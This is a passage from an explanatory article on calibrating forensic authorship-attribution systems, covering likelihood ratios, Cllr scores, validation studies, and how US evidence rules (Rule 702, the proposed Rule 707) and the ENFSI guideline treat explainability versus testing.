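Cllr = ½ × [ average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs ]

A perfect program would score 0. One that always gave a ratio of 1, meaning that the evidence favours neither side, would score 1, and a score above 1 means that a court would be better off without the program. The measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. A ratio of 100 carries a penalty of 0.014 if the texts are by the same author and 6.7 if they are not. Researchers have not agreed on what score is good enough.

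Ghatpande and colleagues tested seven systems on Japanese blog posts by 2,287 authors, using two posts of about 1,000 characters from each. They divided the authors into five groups and rotated them, so that no system calculated ratios for people whose posts had trained or calibrated it. Five systems used features that people can read, such as pairs of adjacent characters, pairs of adjacent parts of speech, and the character before each comma. The other two used neural networks that turn a post into a long list of numbers with no readable meaning. The seven systems partly measure the same habits, so the researchers combined them with logistic regression, which accounts for the overlap when weighting them.

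| Best combination | Cllr | Equal error rate | Strongest ratio against a true author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable features only | 0.440 | 11.8% | About 32,000 to 1 |
| Neural networks only | 0.362 | 10.4% | About 3,100 to 1 |
| Both kinds | 0.325 | 9.3% | About 250 to 1 |

The equal error rate is the share of mistakes at the threshold where the program wrongly matches texts by different authors as often as it fails to match texts by the same author. Combining both kinds of system led to fewer mistakes and made the worst ones much less extreme. The researchers picked the best of 120 combinations by its test results, which slightly overstates its performance. Using all seven systems was almost as good, with a score of 0.329.

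Even the best combination produced one ratio of about 10²⁸ for two posts by the same author. Ghatpande and colleagues call this implausibly large, since it exceeds typical values for DNA. The high ratio is easy to explain, because the author often typed several commas in a row and spelled words in unusual ways. These habits are good evidence that one person wrote both posts, but a study of 2,287 authors cannot show that the chance of a coincidence is one in 10²⁸. An expert could therefore correctly identify the commas as a reason for the high ratio and still give the jury a number that the study does not support.

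The test was also easier than most real cases. Each author's two posts came from the same blogging platform and the same twelve months, while an investigator may have to compare a threatening letter with text messages. The posts date from 2008 and 2009, before people could ask a chatbot to rewrite their messages. Mikros reports that language models write with more standard grammar than people do, which removes many of the irregularities that identify an author.

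### Calibration without calibration data

Barlow and colleagues looked for a simpler way to correct LambdaG's inflated scores. LambdaG first replaces words that reveal the topic with their grammatical category, so "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". It then estimates how probable each word is, given the words before it, in the suspect's known writing and in samples of other people's sentences. Each word's contribution to the score is the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, so a reader can see how much each word added, as with the weights of a linear model.

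They tried two corrections that need no calibration model:

Square Root Correction = raw score / √N

Hapax Correction = raw score × V / N

N is the number of words and punctuation marks in the disputed text, and V is the number that occur only once in it (linguists call these hapax legomena). Both corrections reduce the effect of repetition. The tests covered 13,146 pairs of texts from 15 English collections. The table shows Cllr for five of the collections.

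| Texts | Logistic regression | Square Root | Hapax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 0.219 | 0.253 | 0.226 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.302 | 0.437 | 0.313 |
| Enron emails | 0.518 | 0.505 | 0.479 |
| Newspaper articles | 0.808 | 0.804 | 0.856 |
| Academic papers | 0.888 | 0.756 | 0.777 |

When each collection is weighted equally, the Hapax Correction did at least as well as logistic regression in 45.4 per cent of tests, and the Square Root Correction did so in 25.2 per cent. The type of text affected the results far more than the choice of correction. A linguist who cited the result for chat logs in a case about academic papers would greatly overstate the method's reliability.

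Logistic regression did best on long texts. On emails from a defunct technology company, its Cllr fell below 0.005 in some tests with at least 3,500 words of known writing. It was also less dependable, with some Cllr values above 1, probably because the researchers had only 40 pairs to calibrate it. The Hapax Correction failed when the known writing was only about 100 words long.

Both corrections are simple enough to explain to a jury, but they can disagree widely. Suppose a disputed text has a raw score of 30 and contains 900 words, 90 of which occur only once. The Square Root Correction divides the score by the square root of 900 and gets 1, a likelihood ratio of 10. The Hapax Correction multiplies the score by 0.1, the share of words that occur only once, and gets 3, a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Only tests on similar texts can show which ratio is closer to the truth, and Barlow and colleagues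 have no mathematical proof of why either correction works. They accept that a linguist must still validate the method for each case, so the corrections save only some of the work of collecting data.

### Readable or validated?

A court may have to choose between a neural network with a known error rate and a linguist's list of shared features, which is readable but has no known error rate. The argument for the network is that jurors need to know how far to trust a conclusion, and only testing can establish this. They can understand every item on the list without knowing whether such lists point to the wrong person in 1 case out of 100 or 1 out of 3.

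An error rate applies only to conditions like those of the test, and real cases often differ. A readable method gives the defence a chance to notice the difference. If a program has linked two messages mainly because both discuss football, a lawyer can object to that only if the method shows the words it relied on and not just a similarity of 0.9. Barlow and colleagues add that simple methods help jurors assess what an expert tells them. Validation also has to cover the right population, since a defendant who writes in a second language may be unlike anyone in the test.

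The first argument is stronger when the list has no measured error rate, because being able to read the list does not make up for not knowing how common its features are. But courts seldom have to choose between the two, since researchers can test readable methods too. In the Japanese study, giving up the neural networks raised the equal error rate only from 9.3 to 11.8 per cent, a gap small enough that a court could reasonably prefer the readable system. If only an opaque method performs well enough, the defence should be able to run it on texts it chooses, including texts by people like the defendant.

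### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in American federal courts. The side that calls an expert must show that four things are more likely than not: the testimony will help the judge or jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case.

*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) gave judges a list of factors for assessing reliability:

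- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and journals have published it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how experts apply it
- whether the relevant scientific community accepts it

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this approach to experts who rely on experience instead of science. The factors are a guide, and a judge may admit a method that does poorly on one of them. None of the factors concerns whether people can understand how the method works internally, although an expert who cannot explain a program will struggle to show that it suits the case.

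In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal court in New Jersey applied these standards to authorship testimony. The court allowed an FBI agent to point out similarities between disputed writings and the defendant's own, but not to testify that the defendant had written them, because the field had no known error rate and no recognised standards.

The compromise excluded a conclusion that nobody had validated, but it admitted the similarities without any measure of how common they were. Jurors then had to guess the likelihood ratio themselves, although they knew less about language than the agent did. With a calibrated ratio from a validated program, jurors would know how strong the evidence was and could decide for themselves who wrote the text.

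### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, so it is unclear whether it applies when no expert testifies. A technician who knows only how to run a program could present its output, and the defence would have no one to question about its reliability. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published for public comment a proposed Rule 707, which would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert.

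The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafted the proposal, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. According to LexVisio (2026), the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules already deal with sophisticated computer analysis. The Justice Department took a similar view, according to the law firm Proskauer. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer unreliable machine evidence. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that current rules already allow such evidence without an expert. Her reply is convincing, because a rule that adds requirements can hardly make such evidence easier to admit. It is more plausible that lawyers might misread the rule as an invitation to offer it.

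On 7 May 2026, the committee revised the text but decided not to move it forward. Its June report to the judiciary's Standing Committee sets out the new version, which covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence. The definition is still broad. It includes any machine-based system that makes predictions for goals people have set, so even the threat classifier with two weighted words would seem to qualify.

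Under the revised text, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though other proof could be enough in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. Under a draft note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access to it.

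Under the draft note, a judge should usually find that a system nobody can explain has not been shown to be reliable. The party offering the evidence can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by proving, for example with validation studies, that it makes few errors. Testing can therefore substitute for explanation, but an explanation alone is not enough because the rule's main requirements include reliable methods.

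The committee met again in Boston on 15 October 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an opening panel on deepfakes, which raise the separate question of whether a recording or document is genuine. Law360's undated report *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. The revised Rule 707 would need a new round of public comment before it could become law, so for now judges must rely on Rule 702 and the other existing rules.

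### A European standard

In 2015, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) issued a guideline on how experts should report the strength of evidence. It requires them to consider at least two competing hypotheses and to state how probable the findings are under each, which amounts to reporting a likelihood ratio. Experts may not state how probable the hypotheses themselves are. Ghatpande and colleagues note that the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales also supports likelihood ratios.

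Under the guideline, experts should give reasoning that others can follow and conclusions that can withstand questioning. They should base their probabilities on data where possible, but they can fall back on documented training and experience. Experts can therefore apply the guideline to features that nobody has counted, such as a rare misspelling, but this also allows some ratios that rest on an expert's impression.

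| Standard | Weight given to explanation | Weight given to testing |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 702 with the Daubert factors | Not a listed factor, but the expert must connect the method to the case | Testing and error rates are listed factors, though a judge may admit a method without them |
| Revised draft of Rule 707 | An unexplained system usually fails | Strong validation can make up for a missing explanation |
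| ENFSI guideline | The report must show how the expert reached the ratio | Data are preferred, but documented experience can fill gaps |

The US Federal Rules of Evidence mostly do not apply at several stages where classifiers matter most, such as when a judge issues a search warrant, decides on bail or passes sentence. They also do not govern a detective's use of a score to choose whom to question. A classifier's output can therefore influence who is put on trial even if a judge would exclude it from the trial itself.
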